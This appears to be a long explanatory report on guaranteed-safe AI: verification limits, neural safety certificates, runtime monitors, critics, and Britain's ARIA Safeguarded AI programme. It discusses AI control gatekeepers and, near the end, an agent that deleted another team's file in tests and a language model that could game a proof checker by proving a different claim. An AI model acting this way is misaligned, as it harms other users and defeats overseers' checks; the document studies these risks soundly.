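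CSER replies that engineers need to verify only the programs they plan to use, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to verify. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection by assuming that the machine runs arbitrary programs as subroutines, in ways nobody can predict, but CSER answers that engineers could build it not to do so.

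The first part of the reply is right, but the second is weaker than it was in 2021 because AI agents now routinely write and run programs. A gatekeeper could still require a proof for each program before it runs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, since the gatekeeper can return "unknown" and block the program.

Refusing every system that lacks a verified certificate has an advantage over testing. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe systems. A developer who submits 20 different unsafe systems has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. With a sound verifier, none would pass even if she submitted thousands, as long as the model and the verifier's code are correct.

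Any sound verifier that always gives an answer must reject some safe programs, or it would decide an undecidable question. It must reject infinitely many, because a finite number could be handled with a list of exceptions. We can't tell from the theorems whether these include programs anyone wants. Programmers of safety-critical software often require a fixed limit on every loop, which makes halting trivial to prove, and they still write useful software. Neural controllers are currently harder to certify. In the nine-room task, a set of controllers avoided every unsafe area in the plotted trips, but the proof only reached 33%, so a 90% threshold would have ruled them out.

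Refusing a safe medical system could lead to deaths, and a developer whose best system gets an "unknown" result has a reason to deploy it anyway, particularly if a rival has already deployed its own. If refusing a system means switching to a backup controller, as in a moving car, someone has to verify the backup too.

So the impossibility results rule out a universal verifier, which guaranteed safe AI doesn't need. The more serious worry is that nobody may be able to verify any of the most useful AI systems in practice. CSER concedes something close to this when it says that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict, even if they are predictable in principle.

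### Safe, trusted and general

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proved that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, but its definitions are unusual. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

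In the simplest version of the proof, the system is a program A that tests whether other programs halt and always returns an answer. A second program, G, runs A on G's own code. If A returns "halts", G loops forever. Otherwise G halts at once. If A is safe, it can't return "halts", because that answer would be false, so G halts. Anyone who accepts that A is safe can follow this short proof, but A can never return the correct answer, so it is not an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding paths in graphs, and for systems that give probabilities matching how often programs halt.

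The proof is correct, but it disqualifies a system for failing a single problem, and G is built from A's own code. A second system that trusts A could solve G easily. A could fail on G and still outperform people at every task they care about. Panigrahy and Sharan write that real deployments may rely on more practical definitions, and they don't argue that human reasoning is beyond machines in general.

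The theorem also doesn't apply directly to reach-avoid guarantees, because it defines safety in terms of true and false answers, while a reach-avoid specification concerns which states a system passes through. A system that gives only correct answers would be safe under the theorem's definition, even if those answers explained how to make a pathogen. A warehouse robot can have a certified 95% chance of reaching its bench without ever making a claim about a program. The theorem does apply to the verifier, which has to return "unknown" for some programs that people who trust the verifier can prove correct.

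## What is a certificate worth when the model of the world is wrong?

The counter starts at 3, succeeds at 0 and fails at 10. The engineer's model gives it a 0.4 chance of stepping up, and her certificate with base 1.4 guarantees success with probability 0.94. If the true chance of stepping up is 0.45, the counter succeeds only about 87% of the time, so the guarantee is false even though the proof is correct.

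The decrease condition fails. In the model, the expected value of 1.4<sup>x</sup> after one step is about 0.989 times its current value. In reality the factor is 0.45 × 1.4 + 0.55/1.4, or about 1.023, so V rises on average and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

The guarantee would still have held if the error had been smaller. With base *b*, V falls on average whenever the chance of stepping up is below 1/(*b* + 1). For base 1.4, the guarantee of 0.94 therefore holds as long as that chance is below about 0.417. Base 1.49 gave a better guarantee, 0.956, but its limit is about 0.402, so the engineer would give up nearly all her margin for error in the model by choosing it.

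### A certificate for a whole range of models

If the engineer knows only that the chance of stepping up lies between 0.35 and 0.45, she can require V to fall on average for every value in that range. The function

V = (1.2<sup>x</sup> − 1)/(1.2<sup>3</sup> − 1)

meets this requirement, because its limit is about 0.455. V is about 7.1 at 10, so it guarantees success with probability 0.86 throughout the range. The guarantee holds even if the chance changes from one step to the next, since the decrease condition looks only one step ahead.

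Her new model overapproximates the real counter as long as the true chance is in the range. She also treats her uncertainty as Knightian, meaning she doesn't claim that any value in the range is more likely than another.

The price is a lower guarantee. If the true chance is 0.35, the counter succeeds 98.9% of the time, but she can still promise only 0.86. The price rises quickly as the range widens:

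| Highest chance of stepping up in the range | Best guarantee any certificate could approach |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.958 |
| 0.42 | 0.933 |
| 0.45 | 0.872 |
| 0.50 | 0.700 |
| 0.55 | 0.477 |
| 0.60 | 0.284 |

If she allowed every chance from 0 to 1, her model would certainly include the truth, but she could guarantee nothing.

The range itself may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in a world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 per step, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only about 0.37, even with a perfect proof. Without a deadline, it tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

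Bounding the length of a run limits how much model error can weaken the guarantee. If the chance of stepping up is at most 0.45, the counter falls by at least 0.1 per step on average, so a run from 3 takes at most 30 steps on average. The probability that the model fails at some point during a run is then at most 30 × 0.001, or 0.03, and the guarantee drops from 0.86 to 0.83. A power grid's operation has no natural end. For such systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deployment for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This helps only if someone also compares the model with new data, because a system can keep passing the same check against the same wrong model.

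### Learning the model from data

Engineers often have to estimate the equations of motion from recorded runs. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) computed guarantees for cases where the estimated model is a Bayesian neural network. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights, rather than the single value per weight of an ordinary network, and the distribution reflects how well different values fit the data. Where data are scarce, the plausible networks give a wider range of predictions.

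Their method divides the state space into cells and works backwards from the deadline, as in the example of the robot one step from the bench. For each cell, it computes a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely that accounts for both the spread of plausible networks and random noise.

They tested it on a simulated puck that slides around obstacles to a goal within 50 steps. The puck's state has two position variables and two velocity variables. They first certified a controller trained in the usual way, then built a second one by choosing, in each cell, the action with the highest guaranteed probability of success.

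| Obstacle layout | Controller | Success in simulation | Average guarantee over all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Trained | 79% | 0.21 |
| First | Built for the guarantee | 94% | 0.79 |
| Second | Trained | 81% | 0.19 |
| Second | Built for the guarantee | 94% | 0.60 |
| Zigzag | Trained | 82% | 0.19 |
| Zigzag | Built for the guarantee | 100% | 0.71 |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the average guarantee includes cells far from any sensible route. But the second controller did better on both measures in every layout. Certifying a controller took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and building one took about eight hours.

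These guarantees hold only for the distribution that the network learned. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly, so Wicker and colleagues compared two approximations on the first layout. One of them, variational inference, is known to understate uncertainty, and its estimates of uncertainty were five to ten times lower than the other's. It also gave the trained controller a higher average guarantee, 0.40 compared with 0.21, and the proof cannot show whether the lower uncertainty was justified.

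The method also makes the less obvious assumption that weights are drawn anew from the distribution at every step, so errors that persist in reality can average out in the model. Suppose the counter's chance of stepping up is either 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability, and stays the same for the whole run. It then succeeds with probability 0.85. If the model instead picks one of the two values afresh at each step, the chance of stepping up is always 0.4, and the calculated probability of success is 0.958. The first calculation better describes a robot with a worn wheel, because the wheel stays worn for the whole run.

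### When one part of the world changes

A model can also be right when the engineer certifies the system and wrong a month later. Training and checking a new certificate takes time, and she may not yet have a model of the new conditions. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to recover part of the old guarantee if she knows *where* the change happened.

The method treats the changed region as if it were unsafe. Let *m* be the lowest value of V in that region. By Ville's inequality, the system enters the region with probability at most 1/*m*, so the new guarantee is the lower of 1 − 1/*m* and the old figure. If *m* is below 1, no guarantee remains. Lutz and colleagues proved that the same certificate and controller cannot give a better guarantee without some information about the new behaviour.

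For the counter with base 1.4, suppose something unknown has changed at 7, 8 and 9. V is about 5.5 at 7, so the guarantee falls from 0.94 to about 0.82. V is 1 at 3, where the counter starts, so the guarantee falls to zero if the change affects 3.

The test used the nine-room floor from the earlier experiment by Žikelić and colleagues. In one example, a certificate guaranteed that a robot would get from the middle room to the room on its right with probability 0.88. When water spilled in a neighbouring corner room, the guarantee fell to 0.70 because the robot might slide in by accident, though it had no need to go there. For a longer journey whose planned route went through the wet room, the guarantee fell to zero. The program then used existing controllers and certificates to find another route with a guarantee of at least 0.33.

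VeRecycle's guarantee for the whole journey averaged 0.38 across seven possible locations of the change. Retraining all the certificates from scratch gave only 0.20, and retraining from the old ones gave 0.42. Training from scratch took about 15 minutes per certificate, while VeRecycle cut the computation by a factor of about a thousand. When the change was in a room next to the final one, VeRecycle averaged only 0.24, against 0.40 for retraining from the old certificates.

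The method works only if someone has noticed the water and behaviour outside the marked region is exactly as before. It can't help if the robot's tyres have worn down, since that changes its motion everywhere, including at the start.

### What a camera adds

So far, the controller has received the system's state as input. A robot with a camera receives an image instead, and even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. The verifier has to account for every image the camera could produce from each position, but the equations of motion don't describe those images. The image also depends on the light, dirt on the lens and whatever else is in view. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that safety is also hard to express in pixels, because the unsafe set consists of places rather than images.

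A common shortcut is to prove that the controller still works if every pixel changes by a small amount. Estornell, Jung and Everett argue in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) that this doesn't match how images vary in reality. If the camera turns slightly, the edge of a dark shelf moves across the picture and some pixels go from black to white, which is far more than the permitted change. The permitted changes also include faint speckle patterns that no camera would record. Their method instead describes how the picture shifts and turns as the state changes.

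*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a neural network. This network generates an image from the state and some extra numbers, called latents, which represent everything else that affects the picture. The procedure divides the starting set into cells and looks for failures in each cell by simulating many combinations of starting states and latents. To prove a cell safe, it computes bounds in a chain:

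1. It bounds the images that the network could generate from any state in the cell with any permitted latents.
2. It bounds the actions that the controller could take in response to those images.
3. It bounds the states that those actions could lead to, and repeats the process from there.

If the bounds are too loose, the procedure refines them or works backwards from the unsafe states.

Requiring the proof to hold for all permitted latents is another overapproximation, so the proof can fail even when the controller is safe. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latents, so that each state produces exactly one image. This leaves less to bound, but the model contains only one of the two images that a robot would see when passing the same shelf at noon and at dusk.

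With or without latents, the proof concerns a network that imitates a camera. Testing has to establish whether the real camera's images fall within the range that this network can generate, and a person in an unfamiliar costume may be enough to put an image outside that range.

### Watching for a wrong model

Nobody can prove that the model is right, but engineers can watch for signs that it is wrong. A runtime monitor could record how often the counter steps up, but it would need about 1,000 steps to tell a probability of 0.45 from one of 0.40 with a 5% risk of error either way. That is about 60 runs, and about eight would have failed by then. A monitor works better when a single observation can expose the error, such as a robot moving twice as far as the model allows.

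Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, proposed monitoring the certificate along with the system. At each observed state, their monitor checks the conditions of a barrier function and raises a warning if one of them fails. The warning can come well before a collision. The monitor needs no equations of motion, because it compares the function's value at one moment with its value at the next. They used the states that had triggered warnings to retrain both the controller and the barrier function.

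Yu and colleagues tested their repair method on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Before retraining, the drone spent 93.99% of its time out of collision. Retraining on the collisions alone raised this to 96.61%, and retraining on all the warnings raised it to 99.13%, which still left about a second of collision in each two-minute run. The retrained function also violated one of its own conditions about 9% of the time, so it was not a valid certificate. Yu and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee for the repaired controller.

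Random disturbances make this kind of monitoring harder, because a supermartingale only has to fall on average. A single rise in V could come from a wheel slip that the model already includes.

A monitor can also spread verification over time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes one that formally checks the certificate's conditions during operation, in the regions of the state space that the system encounters. This avoids checking the whole space in advance, the step that limits certificates to a few state variables. However, an engineer may not learn that the certificate is invalid until the system is close to a state where the certificate fails.

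### Taking over in time

A warning is useful only if something can still act on it. In a simplex architecture, a monitor switches control from an advanced, unverified controller to a simple backup before the system becomes unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

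The original design requires a proof that the backup is safe, which can be hard to get. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement, so nobody has to verify either controller. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one action and the backup controller adds a plan for what to do afterwards. A decision module checks the whole sequence against the model. If the sequence keeps the system safe forever, the module stores it and carries out the first action. Otherwise, it carries out the next action from the last sequence it stored.

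Suppose the car from the earlier example, which needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, is travelling at that speed 65 metres from an obstacle. Its advanced controller proposes to continue at the same speed for one second, and the backup adds full braking after that. The sequence needs 20 + 40 = 60 metres, so the module accepts it. A second later the car is 45 metres away and the controller makes the same proposal, which would again need 60 metres. The module rejects it and follows the stored plan, so the car brakes and stops five metres short of the obstacle.

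The module always holds a plan that is safe from the current state, and it replaces that plan only with another safe one. So a car that starts with a safe plan stays safe, however badly the two controllers behave. As with any pure safety guarantee, the proof doesn't show that the car makes any progress toward its destination.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other from the edge of a circle. The backup was a set of collision-avoidance neural networks designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft used these networks directly, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, they stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. The largest test had 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, compared with five variables in the largest system with a full neural certificate. The module can handle so many because it checks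 one planned trajectory at a time instead of every state the aircraft could be in.

In that test, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. The aircraft fly at 807 feet per second, and the simulation included no wind or sensor error, so half a foot of clearance would mean little for real aircraft. In a separate test with seven robots, the module allowed for small disturbances and still finished its check in about two milliseconds. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the approach requires an accurate model, but they don't consider this a heavy burden because ordinary control theory requires one too.

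The design also needs a state in which the system can safely remain. A car can stop at the roadside, and aircraft can fly in separate circles. If a machine has synthesised a dangerous virus and someone has taken the virus away, no backup controller can bring the system back to safety.

### Has the problem only moved?

In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that guaranteed safe AI relocates the safety problem instead of solving it. He said its proponents have to convince people that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on random inputs and has about a million users. He wants verification to be part of a wider portfolio, but thinks some papers claim too much for it.

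Andrew Dickson, another critic, argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to physical objects. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal errors, but no proof covered the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk. He also argued that the most serious threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are too complex to model. Even with the right equations, a simulation would need measurements that nobody can make. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

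Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but she replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be correct, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. Bounds of this kind don't require the complete measurements that exact predictions do. Like the position paper, she adds that every safety method relies on assumptions and that this one at least makes them explicit.

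One of Ammann's examples is less helpful to her case, because it shows that a rough model can be useful but not that anyone can show such a model to be sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to win some of its matches against people, but, as Ammann notes, the simplification has no proven limit on its error.

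The counter suggests a better answer to Hatfield-Dodds, which is that moving a problem can make it easier. Suppose the unsafe level is 20 instead of 10, and the engineer doesn't know the chance of stepping up. In 370 recorded steps, the counter goes up 40% of the time, so with 95% confidence the true chance is between 0.35 and 0.45. The certificate with base 1.2 then guarantees success with probability 0.98. The same 370 steps make up about 25 complete runs. Even if all of them succeeded, the engineer could conclude with the same confidence only that the success rate is above about 0.89. She gains from the certificate because there are more single steps than complete runs, and she can use the model to combine them.

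This gain depends on her assumption that every step follows the same rule, independently of the others. If the counter behaves differently above 10, where it rarely goes, her data would contain little evidence of it. So Hatfield-Dodds is right that the guarantee depends on an empirical argument about the model, which the proof can't supply. Engineers still need to ask directly what could go wrong, as he suggests, because that is how they would think of checking the counter above 10. The certificate complements this work by giving her something precise to investigate, since she knows it fails once the chance of stepping up exceeds 0.455.

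The guarantee is conditional, and proponents plan to use runtime monitors to check whether its condition still holds. Some critics object that a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor, but this objection is mostly about the word "guarantee". The public may nonetheless understand "guaranteed safe" as an unconditional promise, and at least one researcher who works on the approach has called the name a misnomer.

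### The DNA machine

Both critics used the same example, a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products can't harm people. Hatfield-Dodds said such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what all the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson compared the task with the state of the art in 2022, when researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage.

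Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, answered that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. He said he had never proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe. Checking a sequence against a list is far easier than working out whether it is safe, because it requires no knowledge of biology.

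But the harder version the critics discuss comes from Dalrymple and colleagues themselves, whose examples include an AI agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. Its world model is supposed to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The same paper also makes a more modest proposal, a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens.

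Ammann defends a version between these two, the check for proteins that could help a virus enter a human cell. It would compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and model what happens in a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. This is a good answer to the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough, because nobody needs to predict what a virus would do inside human cells if it can't enter any of them.

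Yet the check is sound only for infection by that route. The bacterium that causes botulism harms people with a toxin, which it can produce in badly preserved food without infecting anyone. Dickson mentions another route, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert DNA directly into human cells. The specification by Dalrymple and colleagues also covers toxic substances, so a model limited to viral entry would not overapproximate the harms they want to exclude. Engineers could add checks for these routes, but no proof establishes that the list of routes is complete. The check also needs a model of protein binding that never misses a dangerous match, so a program that is only accurate on average isn't enough.

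A permitted list avoids most of this, but the machine would have to refuse every new sequence until the board approved it, which would slow the research such machines are meant to serve. The list also doesn't address Dickson's point about physical objects. A buyer with a proof about a DNA machine still has to know that her machine matches the one described in the proof, with no faulty part or secret modification. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device, but concedes that they work only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

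Dickson's claim that the most serious threats are too complex to model is therefore too strong for the DNA machine, where a narrower requirement removes most of the complexity, but it holds for the broader requirement that no product ever harms anyone. Nobody has yet described a world model for that requirement that is both sound and permissive enough to allow useful sequences.

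## What became of the British programme to build certified AI?

In 2024, Britain's research agency ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to write sound world models, train AI controllers, certify them against those models and deploy at least one controller. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained and certified the controllers. Its newest grants are for security software with machine-checked proofs.

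### The 2024 plan

The plan gave most of the labour to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, without relying on their word. Dalrymple proposed taking several copies of one such model and training each for a different job. For a power grid, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Some copies question grid engineers, read papers and measurements, and propose pieces of a mathematical model of the grid.
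2. Another copy helps the people affected to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and turns the answer into a specification.
3. People review every proposed change to the model and the specification, as programmers review each other's code.
4. A training program turns one copy into a controller that runs the grid well and is easy to verify.
5. Another copy searches for a proof that, from every starting condition the model allows, the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below the agreed limit.
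6. A proof checker, itself formally verified, checks the proof. The controller takes over only if the proof passes.

This is the full gatekeeper. Dalrymple wanted to limit the copies in the first two steps to roughly human ability, but the controller and the proof search could be far more capable than people.

Barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales were two of about eight kinds of proof that the checker might accept. Dalrymple wanted one language in which an AI system could combine them. Ordinary logic would split a huge or even unlimited state space into a finite number of bounded pieces, and a certificate would supply the numerical bound for each piece. That suits RASMs, whose theory assumes a bounded state space. He suggested training the controller with something like the learner-verifier loop and checking it during operation much as the black-box simplex design does.

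A later edition of the thesis relaxed the standard of proof. Dalrymple wrote that AI systems might not be able to find the proofs, so the programme would also accept some estimates that are certain to become correct only if the computation runs forever. This admitted level 7 verifiers on the position paper's scale, one level below the paper's minimum.

### What ARIA meant to demonstrate

Dalrymple set three goals, each meant to answer a doubt. The specification tool for experts was meant to convince people who doubt that anyone can specify real-world safety. To convince those who doubt that a certified system could compete with an ordinary one, the programme would train a controller for a complex system in simulation, prove bounds on its probability of failure, and show that it outperformed uncertified controllers. Finally, an organisation would run a certified system in production to show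 that someone would actually use one.

The candidate applications included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating radio channels in 5G networks. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand and are hard mainly because they have many interacting parts. He also wanted each problem to come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to far beyond current methods, so that progress would be easy to see.

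The demonstrations also had a political purpose. Dalrymple used a simple game to model whether rival powers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside certified systems until the most dangerous period had passed. He assumed they currently expected certified AI to take 30 years of research and bring about 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI. With those expectations, no party would want the agreement, even if all the others would keep it. He hoped a successful programme would change the expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would make joining each party's best choice as long as the others joined too. These figures are assumptions in a toy model, but they show how much the plan depended on persuading governments and companies.

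ARIA funded 22 theory projects to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates. It offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, which advertises public research funding. Nine more teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

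For the machine learning work, ARIA planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to one non-profit organisation with strict security. Dalrymple wanted secrecy because a method that makes an AI system reliably obey any specification would also work for someone with a harmful specification.

### The cancellation

ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million, then stopped the competition shortly before the deadline. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to expect that general models would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop anyway.

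Dalrymple had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team. When the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, he quickly agreed to do so. He said his reason was that the value of a dedicated team was falling, and did not blame the quality of the proposals or any failure of the mathematics.

The £18 million went to the toolkit, whose scope grew from controllers for physical systems to software, hardware and teams of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall, a program that decides which network traffic to let through. Power grids and air traffic control once connected over dedicated wires but now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. He also thought AI companies would train their models on the toolkit, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases.

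ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for applications in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. The agency's stated reason had little to do with certificates. It had wanted to show governments and companies a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available, but by then such models were openly available.

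Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director.

### The second thesis

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. She therefore emphasised making society more resilient to powerful AI, whoever deploys it. Resilience was also an aim in 2024, but Dalrymple expected it to come from certified AI systems managing infrastructure. Ammann's programme starts with conventional software that AI systems help to write and prove correct.

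Neural certificates are still in the plan. Ammann names reach-avoid supermartingales and control barrier functions among the proofs the toolkit should handle. She calls neural certificates a promising alternative where a direct proof may be infeasible, such as a proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The toolkit should store each certificate with the world model it refers to, keep the counterexamples when a check fails, and pass both to the AI agents searching for the next candidate. Research groups could then use the learner-verifier loop as a shared service instead of each programming their own.

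The rest of the toolkit resembles a database for mathematics. Many AI agents would work on copies of the same model at once, and the database would accept a theorem only with a proof that passes verification. People would mostly review the specifications and assumptions.

### Why software first?

In May 2026, ARIA called for proposals for security software, offering £20 million. It argued that an attacker who can only send data over a network can affect a system only through its code and the machine it runs on. People designed both, so engineers can in principle build a world model that covers everything the system could do, which they can't do for a human body. The specifications can also be short, such as requiring a compression program to always return exactly the original file when it unpacks what it packed.

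The model still has gaps. Many processors are specified only in hundreds of pages of prose, some of it ambiguous. A compiler can introduce faults into correct code. ARIA also excludes attacks that trick people or compromise suppliers, and by the estimates it cites, the remaining attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime.

This kind of verification has worked outside simulation. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran HACMS, a programme that built verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break the software. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

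The main obstacle has been the labour that verification takes. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA expects teams of two to four people. At the seL4 rate, four people working for the maximum of 15 months would verify about 1,700 lines, so the plan depends on AI systems that write proofs. ARIA has budgeted for this, estimating up to £200,000 of computing per eight-week cycle, or up to about £1.6 million over 15 months, out of a grant of £2.5–3.5 million.

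In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent red team then attacks it for a week, and the first team spends the last week studying the results and picking its next target. ARIA pays for the attacks because the specification or the assumptions behind a proof may be wrong. Ammann concedes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that both are still hard to get right for a real system. In this respect the programme has adopted much of what Hatfield-Dodds asked for, with proof as one method among several.

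### Where things stood in December 2026

ARIA planned to start the first security projects in September 2026 and end them all by late November 2027. In early December it had not named the successful teams. A rolling call for further teams remained open. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, applicants in that call's first round were due to hear by 30 November, and ARIA had not set dates for the next round. The whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

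At least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed by September, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Two that concern certificates were still active. Alessandro Abate leads one at Oxford, on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe leads the other at Birmingham, on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. Both also co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 papers on certificates for omega-regular properties. Two other project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system. Results of that kind could matter for power grids, but they are advances in theory, and none is a certified grid controller.

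The application teams have mostly produced groundwork, as the first phase required. One team, led by the start-up HASH, studied the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the field, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and picked out promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA has not reported a learned controller with a safety certificate from any of the nine teams.

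| Goal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tool for writing models and specifications and checking certificates | Pending, with more money and a wider scope |
| Specially trained models to write world models and search for proofs | Dropped; ARIA expects general models to do this |
| Certified learned controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation | Dropped as a funded project; no demonstration reported |
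| Certified AI system in production in a physical industry | Second funding round dropped; possible later |
| International agreement to use gatekeepers | No longer expected in time |
| Verified security software (added in 2026) | Pending; projects end in November 2027 |

None of the original goals has been demonstrated so far. The toolkit is the only one ARIA still funds in close to its original form.

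### Adaptation or retreat?

ARIA describes the change as adaptation, and the evidence for that is good as far as the funding is concerned. General models improved quickly at writing verified code. On a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another. A single team with £18 million would have had trouble keeping up with companies that spend far more, whereas the toolkit can use whichever model is best at the time. The change also did not affect the theory contracts, and it kept neural certificates in the design.

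But better general models don't replace all of the cancelled work. Dalrymple said only that *many* of the missing abilities would arrive by default. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models good at code and proofs, but much less reason to find out how to train a controller whose certificate is small enough to check. A capable AI agent could run the learner-verifier loop, and might invent a better one, but it would face the same exponential growth in computation unless it found some structure to exploit.

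The new demonstrations don't test this either. A verified firewall can be valuable without containing any learned component, and protecting a power grid from intruders doesn't show that a neural network could run the grid safely. Ammann now defines success within the programme's lifetime as a working toolkit and applications to "consequential systems", a phrase broad enough to include a firewall. ARIA still lists grids, supply chains and clinical trials among the fields where it might demonstrate its tools, but it has withdrawn the funding round that would have supported applying them there.

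I think ARIA adapted sensibly to faster AI progress and, in doing so, retreated from certifying learned controllers. The retreat is little evidence of whether such controllers can be certified at a useful scale, because ARIA cancelled the main attempt before the research began. Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature, and has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. Any team funded through that call would have less than a year before the programme ends.

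## Can certificates cover language models and general-purpose agents?

The certified controllers so far have one job and a state of a few numbers. A language model that works as an agent takes instructions in ordinary language, and its next job may be unlike any it has done before. One agent in Gray Swan's tests had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a file that another team was using. An engineer who wants to rule this out by proof could try to prove any of three things:

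- **The weights:** no instruction ever makes the network issue a command that deletes another team's file.
- **Each output:** this particular clean-up script deletes no such file.
- **The surrounding system:** the agent's account has no permission to delete such files, whatever commands it issues.

### Billions of weights

Hatfield-Dodds considers proofs about a language model's weights hopeless. Even a very small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The controllers that Badings and colleagues certified had about 33,000 weights each, so a model with three billion weights is about 90,000 times as large.

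A language model's inputs are also harder to cover than a pendulum's state, which is two numbers within known limits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10<sup>5,000</sup> forms, and the property has to hold for all of them. Whether a command does harm also depends on facts that the weights don't contain, such as who owns a file today.

Steve Omohundro largely agrees. He points to successful proofs about simpler networks but doesn't expect such proofs to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind language models. He argues that nobody needs to verify the network. It can do any computation, provided that it delivers a proof with each solution and a gatekeeper checks the proof before the solution takes effect. Ammann likewise writes that the world model behind a guarantee might contain small neural networks, but nothing close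 to the size of a language model.

### An output with a proof attached

For the shared store, the procedure could go like this:

1. People write a model of the store, which lists every file with its size and owner and describes what each command does. They also write the specification: free at least 50 gigabytes without deleting another team's file.
2. The language model writes a script, along with a proof that the script meets the specification.
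3. A trusted program combines the script, the model of the store and the specification into the exact theorem that needs a proof.
4. A proof checker goes through the proof line by line. It accepts a line only if a fixed rule derives it from earlier ones, and it rejects any proof that has gaps or adds assumptions.
5. If the proof passes, the gatekeeper runs exactly the script that the theorem describes. Otherwise nothing happens, and the language model can try again.

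The language model must not write the theorem in step 3, because it might then submit a valid proof of a different claim, such as that an empty script deletes nothing.

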